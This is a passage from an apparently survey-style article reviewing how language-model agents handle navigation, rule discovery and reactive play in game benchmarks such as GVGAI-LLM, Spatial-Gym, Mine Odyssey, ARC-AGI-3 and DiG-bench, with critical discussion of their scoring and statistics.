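The gap is large, but not all of it comes from collisions with walls. The count also includes steps on which the model chose to do nothing or only turned the avatar. Lost episodes come disproportionately from weak models and hard games, and they tend to last longer, which leaves more room for a long run. The share of all steps that were bumps differs much less, at 62 per cent in lost episodes and 46 per cent in won ones.

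A run of 137 bumps can come from a single misreading, because a model without memory receives practically the same prompt again after walking into a wall. If it has a 99 per cent chance of repeating the move, it will make that move 100 times on average before trying something else. Adding a short history of past moves, which ought to break such loops, produced no statistically reliable change in win rates.

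Li and colleagues used two remedies, coordinate tags and verbal grounding. Coordinate tags list row and column numbers in the prompt, so the model can find the cell above by subtracting 1 from the row. Verbal grounding describes the layout in plain statements and prompts the model to consider what lies in each direction. For the avatar in the maze, this would be "floor above, floor below, wall to the left, wall to the right". Tags help the model locate objects and verbal grounding helps it identify what is adjacent, but it still has to plan the path itself. The prompts included both remedies throughout the main experiments, so the errors occurred despite them.

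The team tested the tags separately on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 25 episodes per game in each condition. With the tags, the win rate rose from 0 to 8 per cent (two wins) in *Aliens* and from 0 to 4 per cent (one win) in *Escape*, and stayed at zero in the other four games. Neither rise is statistically significant, but the test could only have detected a very large effect. In a game with no wins without the tags, the model would have needed six wins with them, or 24 per cent, to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. So it is unclear whether tags help, especially with a better model.

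Not all language models make these errors. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of its 25 episodes of *Escape*, a game that depends heavily on navigation.

### Small models in small mazes

Most GVGAI games mix navigation with enemies, boulders or boxes. The three maze games that Jiwatode and colleagues published in July 2026 have none of these obstacles, and only the avatar moves. In SpatialGame1, the player only has to reach an exit. SpatialGame2 adds a key, and SpatialGame3 has a red key and a blue key with matching doors. Each game has five levels, which grow from 6×6 to 10×10 cells.

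The experiments tested four models from the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They varied whether the model reasoned in writing before answering ("thinking"), how many moves it gave per reply, and whether the prompt included a "causal context". An LLM generates this context from the game file and level layout, as a structured summary of what each action does, what happens when objects touch and how the game ends. Each model played every level twice under each combination of settings. Each row of the table averages over all the other settings.

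| Setting | Win rate (%) | Runs finished (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 7.8 | 98.6 | 0.5 |
| Thinking on | 43.3 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| 1 move per reply | 17.8 | 76.6 | 53.1 |
| 5 moves per reply | 26.2 | 80.7 | 40.3 |
| 10 moves per reply | 31.0 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Without causal context | 24.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| With causal context | 25.0 | 80.9 | 36.5 |

Win rates fell as the games became more complex, from about 33 per cent in SpatialGame1 to 24 in SpatialGame2 and 17 in SpatialGame3. They also fell from about 40 per cent on the easiest levels to 12 per cent on the hardest.

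Thinking made by far the biggest difference. Without it, a model has to name a move before it can trace the corridors. Turning thinking on raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.4 to 70.0 per cent, but the smallest model won nothing with it on.

Thinking also left many runs unfinished, without a win, a loss or a timeout. The team often had to prompt a model again because its reply contained no usable move, which it links to small models getting stuck in repetitive reasoning. With thinking on, the 8-billion model finished 76.1 per cent of its runs and won about 92 per cent of those; the 4-billion model won 88 per cent of the runs it finished. These figures overstate the models' ability if the unfinished runs were mostly on hard levels. Still, they suggest that the two larger models often failed because they didn't give a usable move rather than because they got lost.

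Giving more moves per reply also helped. A model that gives one move at a time might go up from row 3, misread the map at row 2 and come down again. Ten moves from one reply at least belong to the same route. The time per step also falls, because one round of reasoning covers all ten moves. Planning this far ahead is safe here because nothing can block the route in the meantime.

The causal context made almost no difference to the average win rate. The evidence is weak for Jiwatode and colleagues' claim that it helps larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.1 to 43.3 per cent, which is about four more wins in 180 runs, while the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 33.9 to 28.9 per cent. This is not very surprising, because the prompt already contains the rules in prose, and stating more precisely that walls block the avatar does not help a model locate them.

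### Playing without knowing the coordinates

Before these runs, the team tested whether the models could say where the avatar was. In each of the 15 levels, they moved the avatar to ten random empty cells and asked for its coordinates along with the next move. Each model answered 300 questions, half with thinking on and half with it off. The smallest model failed completely. Larger models gave the exact position more often, but performance was poor overall. Thinking brought the answers closer to the right cell, but it clearly increased the number of exact answers only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

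Yet models that did badly on this test could still win games. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that the models navigate by local relations, such as "the wall is to my right", without a complete picture of the grid. That is plausible, since a person can walk through a maze without knowing any coordinates.

There may also be less interesting explanations. A model that numbered rows and columns from 1 when the correct answers started from 0 would get every coordinate wrong by one, even if it understood the map perfectly. A wrong turn in these mazes also only uses up steps, and the game file allows 6,000 of them. From the avatar's position in the SpatialGame2 maze, a player choosing among the five actions at random would reach the exit with the key in at most about 3,100 steps on average. If the runs really allowed 6,000 steps, some wins could have come from wandering. A better check would be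 to see whether a model picks bad moves in the same positions where it misplaces the avatar, which is possible because the localisation test collected both answers.

These results are also weak evidence about the limits of language models in general, because all four models are small. With thinking on, the win rate rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 47, 54 and 70 per cent for the others, and there is no sign that it stops rising at 8 billion parameters.

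### When finding a route is not enough

Larger models have struggled with harder path puzzles. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Spatial-Gym, a set of 1,000 puzzles, 500 of which were used for testing. The player draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start point to an end point, without crossing its own path. The line must also satisfy rules shown in the cells, such as passing through certain dots, separating stones of different colours, or enclosing an area that a given shape fits into.

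At each step the model receives the grid, its path so far, its current coordinates and a list of legal moves, so it can't walk into a wall and doesn't need to work out its position. The best of eight models, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0 per cent of the puzzles, while people solved 98.0 per cent.

Kaesberg and colleagues also ran A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, without giving it the rules in the cells. It always reached the end point but solved only 6.4 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-OSS reached the end point in only 85 per cent of its attempts but was better at satisfying the rules. Most of the difficulty in Spatial-Gym is therefore in choosing a path whose whole shape meets several conditions, which is much harder than finding a way through a maze.

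Here too, the strongest model, GPT-OSS, did worse when it moved one step at a time. It solved 21.6 per cent when it gave its whole path in one reply. Letting it undo moves lowered its score a further 5.8 points below the step-by-step result. Some weaker models did better step by step, mainly because the list of legal moves kept them from giving invalid paths.

The study describes the gap to human players as independent of model size, but its results don't fit that description well. In the step-by-step setting, accuracy within the Qwen3 family rose from 2.6 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.6 per cent at 32 billion. All eight models have open weights, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026, so 16 per cent isn't necessarily the current limit.

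### Finding the way in 3D

The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which tests agents in 30 real places that hobbyists rebuilt in the block-building game *Minecraft*, including the White House and Ueno Park in Tokyo. Each of the 180 tasks names 2 to 12 stops that the agent must visit in order, which may require finding entrances, opening doors and climbing stairs. The team walked the routes to confirm that they were possible.

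The agent sees first-person screenshots and can open a map that marks the destinations, but it doesn't get their exact coordinates. It moves with commands such as "turn to this angle" or "walk forward for two seconds", which it can combine into scripts. There are no enemies. Each task is limited to 500 steps and six hours.

| Model | All tasks (%) | Outdoor (%) | Indoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6 | 87.2 | 81.8 |
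| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7 | 28.0 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9 | 30.4 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.6 | 19.2 | 7.3 |

A model that completes 85.6 per cent of these tasks has a usable grasp of space, at least when it has a map and precise controls. GPT-6 Astra completed almost twice as many tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher than Claude Opus 5. At this rate, general claims about the spatial abilities of LLMs go out of date quickly.

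Weaker models still got stuck, much as in GVGAI-LLM. Cao and colleagues counted periods in which an agent stayed within one block of the same spot for at least ten turns. Such periods made up 2.7 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 51.7 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept reopening the map and processing screenshots without walking on. In the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified a blocked passage, then spent 143 minutes revisiting nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra entered through the same doorway and found a detour in under three minutes.

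The team also gave two of the weaker models extra help. One version displayed the agent's position and orientation, a small local map, and destination markers visible from any distance. This raised the success rate by 6.1 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Another drew a planned route on the ground as a green trail with arrows, which lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 2.8 points and left GLM's unchanged.

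These two models seem to have had trouble following the ready-made route, either because they didn't use the trail or because they couldn't steer along it. If planning had been their main weakness, the route should have helped a great deal. The smaller differences may be noise, since GLM's success rate without any help was 15.6 per cent in the main results and about 18 per cent in this comparison.

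### Text or images

*Mine Odyssey* agents work mainly from images, while GVGAI-LLM agents read maps made of text characters. A text map identifies every object exactly but turns the grid into a single sequence of characters. An image keeps the layout, but the model has to recognise the objects and judge distances. Studies that gave the same model both forms have reached quite different results.

*VisGym* (January 2026) redrew four visual puzzles in ASCII characters. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with text as with images, which suggests that vision is its main weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, worse on another, and showed no significant difference on the other two. All the models did much better with images on matchstick equations, probably because large digits drawn in ASCII characters look distorted.

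Later studies repeated the comparison with newer models:

- Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, used Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. They showed it as a grid of symbols with a legend, as pixels, and in the game's own text format, which describes positions by coordinates.
- Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, replaced the text grids of ARC-AGI-3 with images. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that first-time human players need, and 100 is the maximum.
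- Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, set eight *Minecraft* survival tasks. For this comparison, the game paused while the model was thinking.

The table adds the image test from Spatial-Gym. Scores are out of 100, but only those in the same row are comparable.

| Game | Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-Gym | Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.2 | 2.8 (images added to the text) |
| Craftax | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4 as a grid, 0.3 in the game's own format | 3.7 |
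| ARC-AGI-3, basic software | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 47.3 |
| *Minecraft* survival, paused | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.6 | 38.4 |

In Craftax, the model's score depended heavily on the text format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with the symbol grid as with pixels, but close to zero with the game's own text, though each figure is an average of only five episodes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the grid helps because the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from coordinates. If so, coordinate tags like those in GVGAI-LLM work better alongside a map than in place of one.

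Text has fewer advantages in ARC-AGI-3. Its text grid lists colour numbers rather than naming objects, and the cell directly above any given cell appears 64 entries earlier in the text. Each 64×64 grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text, against roughly 308 as an image. Part of the gap between 13.3 and 47.3 may have other causes, since the text score comes from the official evaluation and Han and colleagues ran the image version themselves.

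The gap nearly disappeared with the full VISTA software, which stores every past frame and lets the model zoom in or read exact pixel values. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0 with images and about the same with text, although images used less than half as many tokens. Rendering the same games in 3D lowered the score to 84.1. The rules and levels had not changed, so the loss came from the harder view.

In *LiveCraft*, Claude Opus 5.5 did best with screenshots plus a text readout of its position, orientation, health, hunger, inventory and the block in front of it, which brought its score to 55.8. The other three systems did best with text alone. These figures come from one run per task, and some of the gain has nothing to do with space, since the readout also reports health and inventory.

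Even with the game paused, no model fully completed any of the survival tasks in *LiveCraft* from screenshots with keyboard and mouse control. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 on these tasks, though it completed 73.9 per cent of the tasks in *Mine Odyssey*, which uses the same game and also provides screenshots. But *LiveCraft* requires crafting and fighting, and its agents have to aim the camera and time key presses themselves. Xie and colleagues found that replacing these controls with simpler commands hardly helped when the model had to locate its targets in a screenshot. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the scene as text, the same commands raised its score by 42 points.

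## Symbolic dynamics: knowing how things change

Symbolic dynamics are the rules by which the things in a game change, appear, disappear or turn into one another. In the maze from the first section, a player with perfect spatial grounding could point to the key and the exit and describe the route between them without knowing that touching the key turns the "nokey" avatar into a "withkey" avatar, or that only the "withkey" avatar can open the exit.

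Benchmarks test this knowledge in different ways. Some state the rules, and the player has to apply them. Some also change an entity's symbol during play, so the player has to recognise the entity by its new symbol. Others state no rules, and the player has to discover them by acting. A model can be good at applying rules but poor at discovering them, and a single score for "understanding the game" doesn't show the difference.

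### Applying a rule several moves ahead

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box one cell by walking into it, if the cell beyond the box is free. The player cannot pull boxes. In this small level, invented for illustration, `A` is the avatar, `b` is a box and `o` is the hole where the box has to go.

```
wwwwww
w....w
w.b..w
w.A.ow
wwwwww
```

Pushing the box up is legal and looks harmless, but it makes the level unwinnable. The box ends up against the top wall, and the avatar would have to stand inside that wall to push it back down. The box can now only slide left and right along the top row, so it can never reach the hole. The player can keep moving, with no sign that the level is lost. The winning sequence takes seven moves: left, up, right, right, up, right, down.

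A model that can state the rule may still push the box up, because it must apply the rule to later positions to find the problem. On the human-made Sokoban levels described earlier, six of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested won none of their 25 runs, and two won one each. DeepSeek-r3.2 won six, but Gemini 3 Flash did better than it on the generated levels.

Li and colleagues attribute Gemini 3 Flash's poor result on these levels to early mistakes that it could not undo. That is plausible, but a lost game doesn't show whether the model failed to foresee the dead end or misread where the box was. Recording the first push that made the level unsolvable, along with the model's stated reason for it, would help tell these apart.

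### Recognising the avatar after it changes

Li and colleagues found that once the avatar had picked up the key, some models, including a Gemini Pro model, mistook "withkey" for a new, unrelated entity. These models often responded as if the avatar had disappeared or could not act. The prompt contained both the rule for the change and the updated list of symbols, and o3-mini handled the same information correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning caused the errors, not the prompt.

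The standard prompt has no history, so the model never sees the avatar change. It receives a map with a "withkey" on it, a sentence saying that an avatar becomes "withkey" when it touches a key, and the avatar's coordinates. It has to infer from these that "withkey" is the figure it controls. A person watching the screen has an easier task, because the new figure appears where the old one was moving.

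The prompt may still be partly at fault even though o3-mini succeeded, since a strong model can often make sense of confusing text. Renaming the sprite "avatar with key" would be a simple test. If the confusion stopped, the odd label was the problem, and the models could follow the change itself. Li and colleagues don't report how often the confusion occurred, so it is unclear how many lost games it explains.

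### ARC-AGI-3: no rules and no stated goal

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, released games without explaining to players what the keys do or what counts as winning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based puzzles on a grid of 64×64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

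Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that must match a target in shape and colour. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol. Moving uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover these rules by moving around.

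The designers allowed only very basic prior knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. They avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures of things like keys, so a model can't rely on knowing that keys open doors. They also tested the levels against random play, aiming for less than one win in 10,000 tries, although random play beats the first level of LS20 about once in 355 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 hidden games are harder and use largely different mechanics.

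### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

RHAE, the score mentioned earlier, rests on the idea that an agent which understands a game should need few actions to win it. Thinking and using tools cost nothing. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level score is

S = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio of baseline to agent actions is 0.1. Its square is 0.01, so the agent scores 1 per cent for the level. Without the square it would score 10 per cent. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent.

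Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k of them, the game score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

where S is 0 for every level that the agent did not complete. RHAE is the average of E over all games. The first term is a cap. An agent that completes four levels out of six can score at most 10/21, or 48 per cent, however fast it was. If its only success is the 1 per cent on the first level, it scores about 0.05 per cent for the game.

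The paper is inconsistent about the limit of 1.15. The formula applies the limit before squaring, so a level can score up to 132 per cent, but the text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. For example, an agent might use half the baseline's actions on the first five levels of a six-level game and twice the baseline's actions on the sixth. Under the formula, it scores 100 per cent for the game, because its surplus on the early levels makes up for the last one. If each level is capped at 115 per cent, the agent scores 89 per cent.

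To save money, the official test also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The agent in the 10-against-100 example would have to stop at 50 actions and score nothing. The paper calls the effect of this rule negligible, since a level that took so long would earn less than 4 per cent anyway. But an agent that is slow to understand the first level also loses the chance to play the later ones, which account for most of the score's weighting.

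### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

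For each level, the team ranked the people who finished it by their number of actions and took the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people finished. People who gave up do not count. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each game. A typical participant would score well below 100, and on some late levels the baseline may depend on only two or three people.

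Even so, the gap at launch was enormous. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on hidden games.

### Writing the rules down as a program

By September 2026, the best agents had nearly solved the public games. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes one successful method in detail, and several other groups developed similar methods that year. The language model writes its hypotheses about the game as a working program, and the software around the model helps it test and use that program in four steps.

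1. **Hypothesise.** The model writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen. One part of the program picks out the objects in the grid, and another part encodes what happens to them.
2. **Certify.** The software replays every action so far through the program and lists each case in which the prediction differs from what really happened. The model then revises the program.
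3. **Plan.** The model chooses a target, such as completing the level or reaching a spot where it can test an idea. A standard search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that gets there inside the program, which costs no actions in the real game.
4. **Act with verification.** The software carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the model.

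The third step is what a tree-search agent does with a forward model, except that here the agent has written the forward model itself.

On the third level of LS20, the program predicted that the carried symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the replay, the program predicted 138 of the 139 recorded steps correctly. The model added a rule for the marker that changes colours, and the revised program predicted all 139. A search through 795 distinct positions then found a 15-action route to the goal.

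Replaying the whole history matters because a new rule can break an old one. In AR25, a game in which the player moves shapes and mirrors, an agent without the replay check changed its program to explain a hidden selection marker on the third level. The new program correctly predicted only one of the 16 recorded steps on the first level, while the old one had predicted all 16.

Passing the replay check shows only that the program fits what has happened so far. A wrong rule can go undetected until the agent reaches a situation that exposes it, and the fourth step is meant to catch such rules. In a version without that step, an agent planned a 43-action route assuming it could use a refuelling station twice. The station vanished on the first action, which showed that the assumption was wrong, but the agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

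Exact checking also works only if the games have no randomness. If a monster moves at random, a wrong prediction doesn't prove the rule wrong, so the method would need to predict probabilities.

With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 per cent on the 25 public games and completed all 183 levels with 57 per cent of the baseline's actions. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. After about 2,600 actions, GPT-6 Astra worked out that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Almost 25,000 actions later, it used the same code to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze and predicted every step correctly. By then the software had condensed the model's working memory at least 35 times, so a rule kept only there might well have been lost.

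### Whether the agent needs the program

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games in which humans took the most actions.

| Version | RHAE (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No replay check | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| No step-by-step verification | 52.4 |

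Every removal lowered the score, but the differences may be partly noise. Individual results from the main evaluation average 84.8 for the same model with full Schema on the same ten games. The two full-Schema scores differ by 12 points, which is more than the drop from removing the replay check. Either the score varies a lot between runs or the set-up changed.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one agent on all 25 public games in June and July. The first version only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program. The third was also prompted regularly to replace special cases in the program with general rules. The fourth also had templates and tools for checking the program against every recorded screen. All four could write and run short scripts at any time.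 The table gives RHAE in per cent.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
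| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

Requiring a program had little effect by itself, and it lowered the score in three of four settings. The version with verification scored highest every time, but it used 1.8 to 3.4 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with only a description. A better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of the added parts.

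Each figure comes from a single run per game. In one setting, the verification version scored 4.8 on a game where it had scored 100 with a weaker model. A swing of that size in one game moves the average by almost 4 points, so many of the gaps in the table are too small to trust individually. The consistent ranking is better evidence. If the four versions were equally good, a particular version would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in all four GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 settings.

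With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that kept only a description completed every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, so a strong model doesn't need a permanent program to solve these games efficiently. Zeng and colleagues' comparison suggests otherwise, because the same model at the same effort scored only 62.3 in the ordinary Codex coding tool. But Rodionov's agent also runs on Codex, so instructions and session management can apparently explain much of the improvement.

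Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on the public games, since OpenAI released the model after the games appeared. This is less likely given that Zeng and colleagues list its training cutoff as February 2026, a month before the games' full release. However, the developers had access to these games, as with the Tycho system.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model has since scored 62.7 per cent on hidden games when it could keep only its own visible notes, and up to 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. The model wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. One plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which meant lengthening or shortening mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in that order. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing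 west and carrying nothing. These notes have some of the precision of a program, but nothing runs or checks them automatically.

At maximum effort and with its hidden reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after learning to win. It now finds that models that understand the mechanics generally act about as efficiently as people. The action counts don't show that the shorthand made GPT-6 Astra efficient, because the model also had its earlier reasoning in those runs. The people whose play set the baseline also had no scratch pad.

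### From grids to short strings

An agent may fail an ARC-AGI-3 game because it can't work out the rules or because it can't make sense of a grid with 4,096 cells. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) tries to remove the second difficulty with 70 handmade games in which the screen is a short string of characters, often on one line. As in ARC-AGI-3, the rules and winning conditions are hidden. Many games have a "creative mode" for experiments that don't count towards the step limit, and the score doesn't depend on how many steps an agent takes.

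The third level of game P-3 shows what discovery looks like without a map. The player may ask whether strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a secret rule, and then has to classify eight new strings. Zeng and colleagues recorded how GPT-6 Astra solved it with Schema:

| Working hypothesis | Answers to new queries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | `a` yes | It guessed that valid strings end in a. |
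| Ends in a | `b`, `c`, `d`, `ab`, `ba` no | `ba` ends in a, so the guess was wrong. |
| Starts and ends in a | `aa`, `aba`, `ac` yes | `ac` doesn't end in a, so this was wrong too. |
| More a's than b's | `baa` yes, `abba` no, `cad` yes | All the answers fitted. |

The last three queries were well chosen. `baa` tested whether order mattered, `abba` whether a second b would make a string invalid, and `cad` whether other letters around the a made a difference. The model then classified all eight strings correctly.

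To find out how much of the difficulty came from discovering the rules, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, without any advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, against 18 without the description, so finding the rules was clearly the main obstacle for this model in these games. Applying known rules can still be hard. The models in GVGAI-LLM also received the rules but lost most games, where they had to apply the rules on a large map, often with moving enemies.

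Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The same model had scored 0.4 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in their original form.

This suggests that the grid accounts for much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3, but the comparison is rough. The five games come from the easier public set, while the 0.4 per cent figure is from the hidden one. Some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, so Battleday and colleagues could not reproduce the games exactly, and the conversion may also have simplified the rules. They also used the best run from two different set-ups. A fairer test would run the same model on the original five games with the same number of attempts and the same step limits.

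In the hardest string games, discovering the rules is difficult even without a grid. Claude Opus 5 won 71 per cent of all the games but only 40 per cent of those in the top two of seven difficulty tiers, although each game was solved by at least one person at the first attempt. In September, Zeng and colleagues ran the 21 public games three times with GPT-6 Astra. At medium effort, the plain model won an average of 8.7 games and Schema won 19.3. At maximum effort, they won 18.0 and 20.3. As in Rodionov's experiment, the plain model came closer to the one with extra tools when it reasoned for longer.

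### Learning rules from recorded play

Learning from a recording is harder in one respect than learning by playing, because the learner sees only what the player happened to try, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 or DiG-bench can choose its own experiments. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) made learning from recordings a task for inductive logic programming, a family of methods that search for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The learner received recordings from 50 games and had to produce rules that could have generated them, which proved difficult for existing methods.

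*From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, February 2026) gave language models a similar task, using nine varied GVGAI games. The models had to write a game's VGDL file from a ten-frame recording. They either wrote the file directly or first drew up a causal model, a structured account of which actions and contacts produce which effects, and then translated that into VGDL. The help they received ranged from the recording alone to a VGDL file missing only the interaction and ending rules.

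Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B wrote the files, and four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B itself) judged them against the true file. The judges preferred the version based on a causal model in 52 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the writer. The 81 per cent comes from Qwen3-8B judging its own files, while the other three judges each preferred Qwen3-8B's causal version 67 per cent of the time. When Qwen3-8B had only the recording, the judges chose its causal version 92 per cent of the time. When most of the file was already written, they preferred its direct version.

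These preferences show which of two files looks closer to the original, but both files may be wrong. The study's other measure, text similarity, has the same weakness. In VGDL, `exit nokey > stepBack` and `nokey exit > stepBack` look nearly identical but move different sprites. The highest similarity, 0.955, also came when the models had already received much of the file. Running each generated game on the recorded actions, as Schema's replay check does, would show whether the game produces the recorded frames. Jiwatode and colleagues call for a better measure of whether the rules are right.

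Ten frames may also leave out the rule that matters. In the largest level of SpatialGame2, the exit is fifteen moves from where the avatar stands on the map in the first section, so even a perfect player's first ten frames could not show what the exit does. In the smallest level that Jiwatode and colleagues built for that game, the avatar, key and exit are in one row, and three steps to the right show both the change of sprite and the winning condition. Neither recording shows what happens when an avatar without the key touches the exit. To find out, a player who could choose the next move would have to walk around the key, and the largest level doesn't allow that.

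## Reactive choice: acting while the game moves

In the maze from the first section, only the avatar moves. Most arcade games also have enemies, traffic or falling objects that move whatever the player does. Reactive choice means picking actions in such a world, but researchers use the word "reactive" for two different conditions. In a waiting game, the enemies move one step each time the player acts, so the player has unlimited time to decide. In a clocked game, they move on schedule whether or not the player has decided. An enemy three cells away reaches the avatar after three actions in a waiting game, but after 120 milliseconds in a clocked game that ticks every 40 milliseconds.

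Li and colleagues label four of their six main games (*Aliens*, *Zelda*, *Escape* and *Boulderdash*) "real-time". The label fits the original games, but in all six the GVGAI-LLM engine pauses until the language model replies. A win in *Aliens* therefore shows that a model can allow for moving enemies, but not whether it could do so fast enough for the original game.

Even in a game that waits for each action, choosing "nil" (doing nothing) uses up a step in which the enemies move. Li and colleagues often saw models choose nil when there were keys, switches or portals to use. They suggest that some models may have acted on the false assumptions that the game ran on a timer and that standing near these objects was enough.

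### What a single frame leaves out

Suppose an enemy is at column 5 and the avatar is at column 3 of the same row. After one step, the enemy will be next to the avatar if it is moving left, or three cells away if it is moving right. The map looks the same in both cases, but the best move may differ. A second map, from one step earlier, would show which way the enemy is moving.

The standard GVGAI-LLM prompt doesn't include earlier maps, but six models also played with a history of earlier maps, actions and replies. Adding this history affected win rates most in *Aliens*, a space shooter. Each win rate comes from 25 episodes.

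| Model | Current map only (%) | With history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90b | 0 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 52 |

Li and colleagues advise readers to treat such differences as noise because none passed their significance test. But the test compared five episodes per condition on each level and then corrected for 55 comparisons. No difference could have passed unless at least nine of the 55 comparisons had five losses in one condition and five wins in the other.

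With the five levels pooled, chance alone would produce a change as large as Llama-3.2-90b's about once in 34,000 trials, and one as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's about once in 800. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because repeated runs on the same level tend to resemble each other, but both gains are probably real. The drop for o3-mini is less certain (p = 0.07).

It is less clear that the gains came from seeing which way the aliens moved, because the history also shows a model its own past actions, which could help it carry on with a plan or stop repeating a useless move. o3-mini and Gemini 3 Flash won 80 per cent of their episodes when given one map at a time, so a model can usually win *Aliens* without seeing any motion. History may also do harm, since o3-mini's win rate in *Sokoban*, where nothing moves by itself, fell from 52 to 16 per cent when it received the longer prompt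 with history. Adding only the previous map, or an arrow next to each enemy, would better isolate the effect of seeing motion.

### Why *Boulderdash* beat every model

In *Boulderdash*, the avatar digs through dirt to collect diamonds while enemies roam the tunnels. If the avatar removes the dirt under a boulder, the boulder falls and can crush the avatar or block the way out. The nine models won none of their 375 episodes, including those in which six of them played with history. The levels are winnable, since the best planning agents win more than half of them.

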